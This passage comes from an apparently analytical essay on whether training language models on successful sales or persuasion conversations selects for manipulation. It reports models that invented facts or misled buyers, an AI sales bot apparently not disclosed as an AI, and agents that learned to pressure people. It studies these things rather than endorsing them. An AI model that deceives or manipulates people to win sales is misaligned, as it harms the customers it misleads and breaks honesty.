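The choice of function can still matter during training. The slope of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so rejection fine-tuning gives eleven times as much weight to an extra percentage point of success where the success rate is 2% as where it is 22%. In a sales setting, the success rate was 2% after a customer had refused twice. A developer who collected the same number of successes for each situation would therefore put the most pressure on the most reluctant customers. A firm that trained on every sale would not, because most of its sales come from easy customers.

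Davis and Recht also point out that training on correct answers achieves nothing if neither the model nor the engineer can produce one. Their analysis treats each answer as either right or wrong, as in mathematics. A sales line works on only some customers, so the optimum in sales is to always use the line with the highest chance of success.

### Asking the model for a sale

Return-conditioned learning keeps the failed calls. The developer trains the model on every call, labelled with its result, and then requests the good result when the model is used. With unlimited data and a yes-or-no outcome, this produces the same behaviour as the filter, since both reproduce how sellers talk in calls that end in a sale. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) shows when the method finds a good strategy.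 It proves nearly the same results for imitating only the top-scoring records, so its conditions also apply to outcome filtering.

The main theorem has three conditions:

- Coverage: from every starting point, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the records achieve the requested result.
- Near-determinism: the same action in the same situation leads to the same consequence, except with probability at most $\epsilon$.
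- Consistency: the requested future reward falls by whatever reward has already arrived. A single result at the end of the call satisfies this automatically.

If all three hold, the model's average result falls short of the requested one by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. Conversations with people break the second condition badly. Suppose 22% of calls end in a sale whatever the starting point, a call has thirty seller turns, and customers do something unpredictable after just 1% of them. The permitted shortfall is then about 59, which is useless when the result can only be 0 or 1. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most ten percentage points would require no more than one surprise in about 59,000 turns.

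Chance matters because it puts some bad choices among the successes. In one of the paper's examples, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.1, a good option works 90% of the time and a bad option works 10% of the time, but the demonstrator chooses the bad one 90% of the time. Each option contributes the same number of successes, so the model chooses each equally often and succeeds half the time, whereas always choosing the good option would succeed 90% of the time. If the good option always worked and the bad one never did, the successes would contain only the good one.

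The theorem describes a worst case, and filtering won't necessarily lower sales if the theorem's conditions aren't met. But the firm loses the assurance that its model will find the best available strategy, whether that strategy is honest or dishonest.

A different coverage problem arises when a firm requests a result its sellers rarely or never achieved, such as a $5,000 order from records that stop at $500. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) found that one type of model performed much worse on simulated-robot tasks when they requested higher scores than the data contained. These requests had little effect on another type. The researchers improved both types by giving more weight to high-scoring records and training the first type to stay close to what those records contained.

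In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) present a method that estimates, at each step, the best future result that any record achieved from the current situation, and requests that result instead of a target fixed at the start. This raised the total score across nine simulated-robot datasets to about 602, from 524 for the best fixed setting they tried.

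It would change nothing for the sales firm. When the outcome is yes or no, the best recorded result from almost any point in a call is a sale, so the method would still target a sale every time. It could help if the outcome were the size of the order.

### Joining parts of different records

Filtering by outcome keeps or discards whole conversations. Reinforcement learning methods that estimate values learn how promising each point in a conversation is, assuming the best available choices from then on, and rate each turn by the point it leads to. These methods can use one conversation to learn that a turn leads to a certain point, and another to learn how to succeed from there.

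Suppose some insurance sellers open by asking customers what worries them most, answer honestly, and make a sale on 18% of their calls. Sellers who open in other ways make a sale on 20%. In a few of these other calls, the customer volunteers a worry and an unscrupulous seller exaggerates the danger, which leads to a sale 40% of the time. No seller has ever asked the question and then exaggerated the danger the customer named.

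The filter makes the opening question slightly less common, because it is associated with fewer sales. A value-based method learns to ask the question because it leads to a point in the conversation from which 40% of customers buy. The resulting strategy is to draw out a customer's fear and then play on it.

A model trained on filtered calls could also produce this combination by accident, because it chooses one turn at a time and might exaggerate the danger whenever a customer mentions a worry. But it isn't trained to ask the question because of what could follow. The value-based method's estimate of the payoff could be wrong, because customers who volunteer a worry may be easier to frighten than those who only answer a question.

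Value-based methods can need far less data when success requires many good steps in a row. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed an example in which learning from whole records takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ attempts, where $H$ is the number of steps. For thirty steps, that is a million billion attempts. Value-based methods only need each step to appear somewhere in the data. They outperformed filtered and return-conditioned imitation on most of the paper's simulated-robot tasks, although they can be unstable when data are scarce.

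### Influence that nobody demonstrated

In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) tested recombination on records of pairs of people playing a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players share a kitchen. The players put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it.

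For the first experiment, the researchers recorded 25 long games between pairs of people. In 20 of these, both players followed the standard rules. In the other five, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters, without the partner's knowledge. The researchers then set two new tasks and recalculated the rewards in the recorded games to match. One task doubled the reward when the human partner delivered the soup, and the other doubled it for soups made only of tomatoes. Success required getting the partner to behave differently, and no one in the recorded games had done so intentionally and successfully for these tasks.

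The team trained an agent with conservative Q-learning, a form of offline reinforcement learning that lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data. They compared it with an agent that imitated all the games, one that imitated only the ten highest-scoring games, and one trained by self-play in a simulator. Ten people then played with the agents, for a total of 30 shorter games for each combination of method and kitchen layout.

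The value-based agent scored highest on both the standard and the new tasks. In one game it put a plate on the counter beside its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that this sequence appeared nowhere in the human games, though its parts did. Players had put plates down after picking them up by mistake, and had picked up plates that happened to be nearby.

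In a second experiment, the researchers tried to produce a longer-lasting change in the partner's strategy. Tomato soups were again worth double, and the researchers recorded 20 human games for each of two new layouts. One player knew about the bonus, while the other knew only that some information was missing, so these records probably did contain attempts at influence. The new agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from recent moves. It learned to stand between the partner and the onions until the partner switched to tomatoes, and then to return to its own work.

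This agent clearly outscored plain imitation and ordinary offline reinforcement learning when it played with people. When the partner was a program that always fetched onions, all the methods scored about the same. The agent's advantage with people therefore came from changing how those people played, not from cooking better.

These results come from human demonstrations and include a direct comparison with a filter. They show that removing every successful example of a tactic from the records would not reliably stop a value-based method from finding it. However, the evidence comes from ten people in a cooking game, and the agents deceived nobody. They blocked people's paths, which is closer to mild coercion, and the influence served a goal both players shared. Hong and colleagues leave dialogue for later work and warn that influencing people in pursuit of the wrong objective could do harm.

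### Selecting again and again

A firm can also increase the selection pressure without changing its training method. It deploys the model, records its calls, and trains it on the ones that end in a sale. From the second round on, the demonstrations come from the model instead of people, which makes this repeated rejection fine-tuning. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists repeated training on a model's own output as one of two main ways to build fine-tuning data for research agents, along with copying a stronger model.

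If the lift $L$ stays the same, each round multiplies the odds of a tactic by $L$ again:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ rounds} = \text{starting odds} \times L^n$$

The false deadline starts in 20% of calls (odds of 0.25) and has a lift of 1.5, so its share rises to 65.5% after five rounds and 93.5% after ten. Sales rise only from 22% to 29.4% over the same ten rounds, so a manager watching only the sales figures would see a modest improvement and could miss the spread of the deception. Rare tactics take longer to spread. With the same lift, a tactic that starts in one call per thousand reaches 5.5% of calls after ten rounds.

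This calculation assumes that each model fits its data perfectly and trains only on the latest round of successes. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, instead pools the successes from all rounds and restarts from the same base model each time to avoid drift. If every round supplied the same number of calls that ended in a sale, pooling would limit the false deadline's share to about 39% after five rounds and 46% after ten.

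Repeated filtering also keeps raising a tactic's share only if the tactic actually causes more sales. In the earlier case, sellers used the deadline mostly on customers who were going to buy anyway, and the first filter raised its share from 25% to 35%. A model that can't tell these customers apart uses the deadline on everyone equally, so in its own calls the deadline no longer goes with more sales. Further filtering then leaves the share at 35%, without adding to the first increase or undoing it.

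Finally, customers must keep responding as before, and this tactic must stay ahead of all others. Customers who hear the same deadline every week may stop believing it, which would lower the lift. A better honest pitch could also displace the false deadline, though slowly. Suppose 1% of the original calls use an honest pitch that sells 35% of the time. After ten rounds, the honest pitch accounts for 18% of calls and the false deadline for 77%. The honest pitch doesn't take the lead until the twentieth round.

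### From weak to strong selection

In best-of-$k$ selection, the model writes $k$ candidates for each reply, and a reward model trained to predict how good their outcomes will be picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose 20% of candidates contain the false deadline and the reward model always ranks them first. The chosen reply then contains it with probability $1 - 0.8^k$, which is 36% for two candidates and 97% for sixteen. With the same ranking, these probabilities would hold even if the deadline raised sales only from 20% to 20.1%. With an effect that small, filtering demonstrations once by outcome would barely change the share that contain the deadline.

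Full reinforcement learning keeps updating the model on its own attempts. In the common version that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, a developer turns human preferences into a reward model and then optimises the language model against it. Developers use full reinforcement learning when filtering stops improving the model. *CUA-Master* added it after rounds of fine-tuning to get past a plateau. *Agent Q* (2024), which also concerns AI agents, reports that repeated filtering tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, and notes that only the limited number of rounds keeps a model trained by filtering close to the original.

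The table gives the shares for the sales example, assuming accurate rewards and no penalty for moving away from the original model. The last two columns add the honest pitch that is initially used in 1% of calls and sells 35% of the time.

| Method | False deadline, when nothing works better | False deadline, with a better honest pitch available | The honest pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter pass | 27% | 27% | 2% |
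| Five passes | 66% | 61% | 7% |
| Ten passes | 94% | 77% | 18% |
| Best of 16 | 97% | 83% | 15% |
| Full reinforcement learning, in the limit | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The table's order is only rough, because best-of-2 selects no harder than two filter passes. More selection pressure also doesn't always produce more deception. When an honest pitch works best, full reinforcement learning can make the model entirely honest, provided the model tries that pitch often enough for its higher success rate to affect training. Ten filter passes and best-of-16 both leave the model lying in most of its calls in that case. When the lie works best, it becomes more common with every step down the table. A later section covers an experiment that compared fine-tuning with reward-model selection in political persuasion.

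## Do flattery, pressure and deception win more often in human conversations?

Some manipulative tactics succeed more often than the alternatives, and others less often. Compliments have raised tips and add-on sales. Appeals to guilt were associated with fewer donations in a collection of 1,017 charity conversations. Commission-paid insurance agents in India gave unsuitable advice so routinely that a model could learn it from their conversations even if none were selected by outcome. The false deadline, the running example so far, hardly appeared in the charity conversations, so we can't use them to estimate how it affects the chance of success.

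In some studies, researchers run an experiment and decide who hears the tactic, ideally at random, so they can attribute a difference in results to the tactic. Other studies compare recorded conversations in which the speaker chose the tactic with ones in which the speaker didn't. Records are weaker evidence of cause, but they show whether a single round of filtering by outcome would favor the tactic. Experiments are a better guide to repeated filtering.

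### Compliments

Dunyon, Gossling and colleagues (2010), in *Compliments and Purchasing Behavior in Telephone Sales Interactions*, studied a fitness equipment salesperson's calls with 88 customers. When the salesperson complimented customers, they bought more add-on merchandise and the commission was higher, but they did not buy more fitness equipment. Whether selecting calls by outcome makes compliments more common therefore depends on the outcome used. Keeping every call in which the customer bought a machine would leave compliments about as common as before, while keeping only the calls with the largest orders would probably make them more common.

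Seiter and Dutson (2007) found a similar effect on tips in *The Effect of Compliments on Tipping Behavior in Hair Styling Salons*. Two stylists complimented some of their 115 customers, and those customers tipped significantly more than the rest. Both studies are small and involve only one or two speakers. The speakers also knew when they were paying a compliment, so they may have been warmer in other ways too.

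The compliments in those studies may have been sincere, but Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested flattery that was plainly insincere. According to their university, HKUST, they gave 55 students a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. They measured the students' instant and considered reactions to the store, and three days later asked again about their attitudes and whether they would shop there. The students consciously discounted the flattery, but HKUST (2010) reports that a favourable gut reaction remained and shaped their long-run attitude more than their considered reaction did. The study measured attitudes and intentions, not purchases.

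Flattery can also reduce customers' trust in a seller. Right Attitudes (2020), a personal blog, describes an experiment in which customers trusted a salesclerk less after a compliment, even when the sale was over and the clerk had nothing left to gain. This account is second-hand, so it deserves some caution. Flattery could still increase sales while reducing trust, and a "sold" label would not record the lost trust.

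Gordon's *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* pooled the research on flattery and related ways of winning favour. These tactics had a small positive effect on how people rated someone's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much they liked the person. The size of the effect depended on the tactic and on how transparent it seemed. If customers behave similarly, a firm that selects conversations by how much customers liked the agent would favour flattery more than one that selects them by how well customers thought the agent did the job.

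### Guilt, favours and small first requests

The clearest evidence that some tactics succeed more often comes from *Persuasion for Good*, a public collection of conversations between online workers. In each conversation, one worker tried to persuade the other to donate part of their task earnings to the charity Save the Children. The collection records who donated and how much, so researchers can filter the conversations by outcome directly.

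The original paper, *Persuasion for Good* (2019), sorted the persuaders' moves into seven kinds of appeal and three kinds of question. In the 252 conversations it tested, only one of these ten strategies, giving practical information about how the donation worked, was associated with donations. This is very weak evidence, because the analysis didn't correct for testing ten strategies at once. The categories were also broad. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) defines the collection's "emotional appeal" as eliciting feelings such as empathy, guilt or anger, often through stories. Tactics with opposite effects on donations could cancel out within such a category.

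Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) did a finer analysis in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, using three language models to label all 10,600 persuader turns with 41 strategies. Of the 22 strategies common enough to test, three stood out. The table gives each one's donation rate and lift, and how common it would be before and after a filter that kept only the 545 conversations that ended in a donation.

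| Strategy | Donated, with it | Donated, without it | Lift | Share before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 32.7% | 56.0% | 0.58 | 10% → 6% |
| Commitment and consistency | 63.5% | 51.2% | 1.24 | 19% → 23% |
| Reciprocity | 72.2% | 52.2% | 1.38 | 7% → 10% |

In a typical guilt appeal, the persuader asked whether the other person didn't want to help stop children dying of hunger. Commitment and consistency means holding people to something they have already said or done. Reciprocity means offering something in return, as when a persuader wrote, "I will match your donation myself." That offer is a good reason to give if the persuader means it, and a deception if not. Petrova and colleagues didn't check whether persuaders kept such promises, so reciprocity, the strategy with the highest lift, could include both sincere and deceptive offers.

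A persuader may have turned to guilt because the conversation was already going badly. Donation rates were 46% when the first appeal to guilt came early, 34% when it came in the middle and 16% when it came late. Only the late group differed reliably from conversations without an appeal to guilt. Reciprocity has the opposite problem, since persuaders often offer to match a donation after the other person has seemed willing to give, as the one quoted above did after beginning with "That's great!"

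Petrova and colleagues tried to adjust for this using how positive and how interested the other person seemed. Guilt was still associated with 40% lower odds of a donation, and reciprocity with 2.4 times the odds. The adjustment is imperfect because the persuader's words can change the other person's mood. People did react badly to guilt. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, replies to persuasive turns averaged +0.37, while replies to guilt averaged +0.02 and 27% of them were negative.

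Even so, guilt might have a lift above one when it's used late in a conversation, as in the earlier sales example, where the guilt line came after two refusals. About 5 of the 32 conversations in which guilt first came late ended in a donation, but the analysis doesn't compare them with conversations that were going equally badly when the persuader tried something else.

The labels are also rough. The three models labeled 104, 35 and 36 conversations as containing guilt, and all three agreed on only 16. But the gap in donations was about 23 percentage points under each model's labels, so the finding doesn't depend on which model did the labeling. The increase associated with reciprocity is less certain, because the gap ranged from 6 to 20 points and was not significant under one model's labels.

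Most strategies made no detectable difference. Which categories of strategy people used accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in who donated, by a standard measure of fit. Adding the other person's mood and interest raised that to about 8%. Filtering these records by outcome once would change the mix of tactics only slightly.

The harsher forms of pressure were too rare to test. Only 19 of the 10,600 turns appealed to urgency or scarcity, and 7 used threats or something like them. Bait-and-switch, in which the speaker gets agreement to one offer and then substitutes another, appeared once. Salespeople with a quota may use these tactics more often than strangers raising a dollar or two for charity. The conversations are also a poor guide to debt collection, because a debtor can't end the matter by politely declining.

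Field experiments have tested a milder form of pressure, the foot-in-the-door technique, which starts with a small request to make a larger one harder to refuse. When industrial marketers tried it on the telephone, more people agreed to attend a sales seminar and more turned up, but sales did not increase. A filter would therefore favour the technique if it rewarded bookings, but not if it rewarded sales. This matters in practice because the sales agent Javo, described earlier, learned from a label that counted a booking as progress.

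Delivery can determine whether such a technique works. In door-in-the-face, the person asking first makes a request large enough to be refused, then makes the smaller one they actually want granted. In a field experiment, this worked better when the person had an eager manner and was ineffective when they were watchful and cautious. A text transcript would look much the same in both cases, so a model could learn to copy wording that succeeded because of the speaker's tone of voice.

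### Advice from people on commission

Deception is harder to study in conversation records because a false statement can look like a true one. Audit studies avoid this problem by sending in customers whose needs the researchers already know.

In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2013), Anagol, Cole and Sarkar trained people to visit life insurance agents in India, describe their situation and ask for a recommendation. The choice was mainly between term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a fixed period, and whole life insurance, which combines cover with savings, costs far more and earns the agent a much larger commission. The researchers calculated that term insurance plus a savings account could be worth over six times as much to the customer as a whole life policy.

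In sixty pilot visits, customers said they wanted cover against risk and preferred to save in a bank, but only 9% of agents recommended term insurance. In the main experiment, when term insurance was the suitable choice, 5% of agents recommended it alone and 74% recommended only whole life. Some of their claims were plainly false. One agent said that "term insurance is not for women", and another described a whole life policy as term insurance. Some agents may have believed what they said, though, so unsuitable advice isn't always deception.

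The experiment also tested whether agents tell customers what they want to hear. The researchers randomly varied both what the customer needed and which product the customer had heard was good. Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to recommend term insurance if the customer needed it, and 10 points more likely if the customer had heard it was good. They gave a customer's beliefs almost as much weight as the customer's needs, even when the beliefs were wrong. This is close to sycophancy in a language model. When agents did recommend term insurance, they usually recommended it in addition to whole life insurance, not in place of it.

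Anagol and colleagues suggest that agents do this because contradicting a customer makes a sale less likely. That is plausible, but the researchers recorded only recommendations, not sales. The study therefore shows how common bad advice was, but it can't show whether bad advice led to a sale more often than good advice.

When a practice is this common, selecting successful conversations barely raises its share of the training data, even if the practice is effective. If 91% of conversations contain unsuitable advice and that advice doubles the chance of a sale, keeping only the conversations that end in a sale raises its share to about 95%. A model trained on every conversation would learn nearly the same thing, so the danger in such an industry comes from imitating its salespeople at all.

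Other evidence suggests that customers follow slanted advice. When a pension regulator cut the commission on annuities, which pay a regular income in retirement, annuities lost market share among savers who used independent advisers. This is consistent with advisers changing their recommendations to suit their pay and savers following them. But the evidence concerns which product people bought, so it doesn't show that slanted advice makes a sale more likely.

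The problem extends beyond India. Anagol and colleagues describe an audit in the United States in which financial advisers tended to go along with their clients' existing biases. They also describe a European exercise in which 1,200 mystery shoppers visited advisers in 27 countries and the organisers judged almost 60% of the advice unsuitable. Anagol and colleagues dispute that figure because the organisers counted any recommendation of shares or mutual funds as too risky. American mutual funds sold through brokers performed worse than other funds, even before their higher fees. Customers discover such losses long after the conversation has been recorded as a successful sale. A later section considers whether delayed outcomes make better training labels.

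Agents gave better advice to customers who mentioned having already spoken to a competitor, and worse advice to those who seemed to know less about insurance. When the regulator made agents disclose their commission on one type of policy, they recommended that type much less and switched to another whose commission remained hidden. A model that imitated these conversations could learn the same distinctions and give its worst advice to the customers least able to recognise it.

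### Arguments that changed someone's mind

Change My View is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster marks it with a delta (Δ) and explains why. The delta is an outcome label that the persuaded person supplies.

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) paired each argument that won a delta with a similarly worded losing argument from the same discussion, producing 3,456 pairs. Both arguments in a pair addressed the same person about the same opinion, which deals with one version of the warm-lead problem. The pairing doesn't account for the order of replies, though, and in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two to reply were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth.

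Winning arguments were longer, used calmer language, and contained more links and more words that were not in the original post. The last three differences remained when the researchers cut each pair of opening replies to the same length. Winners also contained more hedges, such as "it could be the case", but that may only reflect their length. Positive words made up a slightly smaller share of winning opening replies than of losing ones. This is some evidence that flattery did not help people win on the forum, though a positive word is not necessarily a compliment.

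Challengers who had a few exchanges with the poster were more likely to win a delta, but none of the 129 who replied six or more times won one. As with late appeals to guilt, their failure to persuade may explain why they kept replying, since people mainly keep arguing with people they haven't convinced.

These features predict the winner modestly. Knowing how an argument's vocabulary overlapped with the original post's was enough to pick the winner in 65% of new pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these features causes an argument to win, but the findings fit later experiments with political chats, covered in another section, in which dense information persuaded best.

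A developer could reasonably expect a filter based on deltas to favour calm arguments with plenty of links. The study compared style and didn't check facts, so it is unknown whether the filter would also favour false arguments. Misleading claims can have links too. The delta label is also broad. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes people who abandon their opinion from those who only modify it and those who concede a good point without fully changing their mind.

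The setting also favours honest persuasion more than a sales call does, because posters have said they are open to changing their minds, moderators enforce rules against low-effort replies, and dozens of other people can point out a mistake.

### More manipulation, much the same effect

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured separately how often a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, manipulates people and how often it succeeds in influencing them. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Because the manipulation came from a model, the results show how people respond to certain tactics but not which tactics human persuaders use.

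Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest talked for at least five exchanges with a model that had secret instructions to argue for one side. For half of these people, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, and for the other half, it was instructed not to deceive anyone or make up information. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

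In the policy conversations, a second model checked every reply for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other. Yet the two versions had nearly the same effect on people:

| Public policy | Cards | Model told not to deceive | Model told to manipulate |
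|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Became much surer of their side | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Gave up part of their payment | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Only people who started out against the model's side could switch to it, and only people who started out neutral or in agreement could become more certain. One version of the model gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, but none of the differences in persuasion between them was statistically significant.

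On the other topics, however, the manipulative version did significantly better on some outcomes, one of the four for investment and two of the four for health. For instance, it got 55% of the people who disagreed with it about supplements to switch, compared with 41% for the other version. The researchers counted manipulative replies only in the policy conversations, so they can't tell whether the tactics caused the difference. The two sets of instructions may also have changed other aspects of how the model argued.

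People were less likely to come round to the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources of information such as the news media. These are correlations within the conversations, not corrected for the number of comparisons, and a model may well appeal to guilt when someone resists, just as a person does. The model that did the checking was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on deliberately difficult ones.

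Still, guilt appeals were associated with failure both when people used them to ask one another for charitable donations and when a model used them in policy debates. Neither study assigned guilt appeals at random, so the shared result supports a lift below one but doesn't show that guilt causes the failures.

### Which tactics would the filter favour?

The evidence supports a different answer for each combination of tactic, setting and label.

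| Tactic and setting | Apparent lift | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compliments, for tips and add-on sales | Above one | Two small field studies |
| Compliments, for sales of the main product | About one | One small field study |
| Offers to reciprocate, for donations | Above one | Correlation |
| Guilt, for donations | Below one | Correlation |
| Small first request, for attendance | Above one | Field experiment |
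| Small first request, for sales | About one | Field experiment |
| Calm wording and links, for changed minds | Above one | Correlation in matched pairs |
| Unsuitable advice, for insurance sales | Unknown, but very common | Audits without sales |
| Deadlines and threats, for donations | Unknown | Too few cases |

The tactics that did badly are mostly ones the other person can recognise as pressure. Someone who feels guilt-tripped can say no, but a customer who is told that term insurance is only for government employees won't notice she is being misled unless she already knows the claim is false. If this difference affects which tactics succeed, selecting demonstrations by outcome would tend to remove the manipulation that customers notice and keep the manipulation they don't. There is little evidence for this, and flattery is a partial exception because it can work even on people who recognise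 it.

How much a lie helps would also depend on how good the truth is. A seller with a sound product at a fair price gains little by lying about it, while a seller whose product has a serious defect may have no other way to make the sale. Language models already behave this way in simulated sales. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found that product quality had a larger effect than instructions or incentives on how often the models misled buyers. Two firms with equally skilled sellers could therefore apply the same filter to their calls and end up with models that differ in honesty because their products differ in quality.

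## What have models trained on successful human conversations picked up?

Models built from successful human conversations have picked up cheerful stock phrases, small talk and, in one case, a tendency to invent facts. The researchers who built or studied these models seldom looked for manipulation, so it is mostly unknown whether the models picked that up too.

### A support assistant that learned from resolved chats

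*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies a chat assistant used by support agents at a Fortune 500 software company. The agents answer technical questions from small business owners in the United States, in chats that last about 40 minutes. The assistant suggests replies, which the agents can send, edit or ignore.

An outside AI firm built the assistant on one of OpenAI's GPT language models. It fine-tuned the model on past chats labelled with their results, including whether the agent solved the problem and how long that took, and it flagged the agents whom the company considered top performers. It then trained the model further to favour replies that express empathy, offer the right technical documentation and avoid unprofessional language. The firm probably didn't train only on successful chats, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe customer service models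 as learning from both resolved and unresolved chats, and they don't say that the firm excluded the unresolved ones. But it still aimed to reproduce what agents do when chats end well.

The researchers had records of 3 million chats by 5,172 agents. Of these agents, 1,636 received the assistant, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. They got it at different times, partly because only two people ran the training sessions. The researchers could therefore compare changes in each agent's work with changes over the same months among colleagues without the assistant.

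Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. They finished chats faster and handled more of them at once, while the share of problems they solved stayed close to 82%. This gain was 36% for the least skilled fifth of agents, but there was none for the most skilled fifth, whose resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones, which suggests that the assistant had learned some of the top performers' habits and that weaker agents picked them up by using it.

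The phrases the model learned to suggest include "I can definitely assist you with this!" and a cheerful offer to get the problem fixed quickly. Both are associated with good outcomes in the records. But agents may be most likely to write "definitely" when they recognise an easy problem, though the study doesn't test this. If so, the easy problem explains the good outcome, and suggesting this harmless-looking phrase for hard problems too would encourage agents to make promises they may not be able to keep.

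Customers' messages became friendlier, with average sentiment rising by 0.18 from about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. Yet surveyed satisfaction did not visibly change. The assistant may have taught agents to soothe people without serving them any better, or customers may have liked faster answers in more fluent English. The sentiment of the agents' own messages doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because it was already 0.89 before they had the assistant and had little room to rise.

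Fixing a problem, such as broken payroll software, usually serves the customer, so customer support is a mild test of whether selecting by outcome teaches manipulation. An agent can still earn good labels by hurrying people off the chat or declaring a problem solved when it isn't, and a label for handling time rewards both. The steady resolution rate and satisfaction scores suggest that these tactics did not become widespread. But the researchers scored the chats for sentiment, topic and fluency, not for false statements or pressure. They also had no second assistant trained without outcome labels, so even if they had found manipulation, they could not easily have attributed it to the labels.

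### Sales agents built from successful calls

A seller can gain from a sale that leaves the customer worse off. *Advancing E-commerce Merchant Telemarketing with Synthetic Data-Driven LLMs* (Gou, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes TeleBot, a model that Alibaba built to phone merchants and interest them in its trading platform. Its developers started with about 3,000 transcripts of successful calls by top sellers.

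Models trained mainly on these calls drifted into small talk because the calls contained so much of it. In one illustrative dialogue, a merchant recognises the venue of a furniture fair, and the model's next line is about remembering a food street nearby. A human seller could say that truthfully, but a model has never visited the street, so the same remark is a small deception even if every seller in the records was honest.

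Gou and colleagues therefore mixed the human calls with model-written dialogues, and less than a third of TeleBot's final training set was close to a human demonstration. Of its 2,575 dialogues, 813 were real calls that a language model had cleaned up and partly rewritten. Another 1,061 were simulated calls in which two language models played seller and merchant, guided by a real call. The remaining 701 were model-written conversations leading up to an expert's answer to a common question.

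The researchers also trained versions without the real calls or without the simulated ones. Another language model, GPT-4.1, then judged all of them in simulated conversations, along with a model that had written instructions instead of sales training. The table gives the percentage of good ratings.

| Version | Varied its replies | Followed the sales strategy | Did not invent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
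| Instructions only | 68% | 75% | 70% |
| TeleBot, all three sources | 95% | 81% | 77% |
| Without the real calls | 89% | 93% | 86% |
| Without the simulated calls | 95% | 77% | 61% |

The version that relied most on real calls invented facts most often. One plausible reason is that human sellers know things that aren't in the transcript, such as what a buyer said last week, so a model that copies them learns to state specific details even when it has no basis for them. The exact figures are uncertain because human raters were more lenient than GPT-4.1, giving TeleBot 90% for not inventing facts. They checked only the full TeleBot and the instructed model.

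This comparison can't show the effect of the outcome filter, since all the calls behind every version were successful. It suggests that imitating good sellers can make a model less truthful even if the sellers did not lie. The score also doesn't separate inventions that help a sale from ordinary mistakes. In another sample dialogue, TeleBot tells a merchant about a buyer who wants 1,000 black office chairs. The merchant has an excellent reason to stay on the line if the buyer exists, but otherwise TeleBot has invented an order that could keep the merchant talking.

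In a live trial, TeleBot and the instructed model each made more than 20,000 calls. Merchants who spoke to TeleBot were 15% more likely to agree to a meeting or give better contact details than those who spoke to the instructed model. Among calls longer than twenty seconds, TeleBot's led to a visit within a week 2.2 times as often. Gou and colleagues judged its performance to be on par with the top quarter of the human sales team.

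The researchers also counted how often merchants said they suspected the caller was an AI, and treated the drop of about 12% as an improvement. They don't mention telling merchants that TeleBot was an AI. If nobody told them, the trial counted a false belief about who was calling as part of its success. The trial did not measure flattery or pressure, or whether the merchants who agreed to meet were later glad they had.

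The telesales study *AI-Salesman* comes closer to measuring deception. Zhang and colleagues present TeleSalesCorpus, a public collection of 2,000 sales conversations. GPT-4 wrote both sides of them, so they are not human demonstrations. Excerpts from real calls guided the simulated seller's style, but its sample instructions told it not to invent prices or be pushy. A model trained to imitate this collection therefore copies a seller that was instructed to avoid some manipulative tactics. The researchers also had more than 8,000 real sales calls, which they have not released, and the paper doesn't make clear which collection they used for their main imitation run.

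GPT-4 rated the models' replies from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including "safety", meaning the absence of false promises, misleading content and other harmful material. Averaged over six sales skills, the safety score was 6.9 before imitation training and 7.1 after it. Factual correctness rose from 5.3 to 5.6. Imitation therefore did not make this model noticeably more misleading, though a few serious lies could leave the average almost unchanged.

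The best version scored 7.6 for safety. It used the library of scripts from successful calls described earlier, so it relied partly on examples selected by outcome, and the score shows no sign that this did harm. But this version had also gone through reinforcement learning, so the library's effect can't be isolated. The reinforcement learning rewarded sound reasoning and similarity to an expert's reply, not sales. The evaluation involved no real sales either, since thirty sales professionals played the customers and voted for the more persuasive and professional replies.

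### Advertisements and headlines chosen by clicks

Advertising provides millions of human-written texts with a measured response to each. Sales calls rarely provide data like this, though unlike ads they are conversations. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a Meta model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Meta trained it first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and used clicks only in the second stage.

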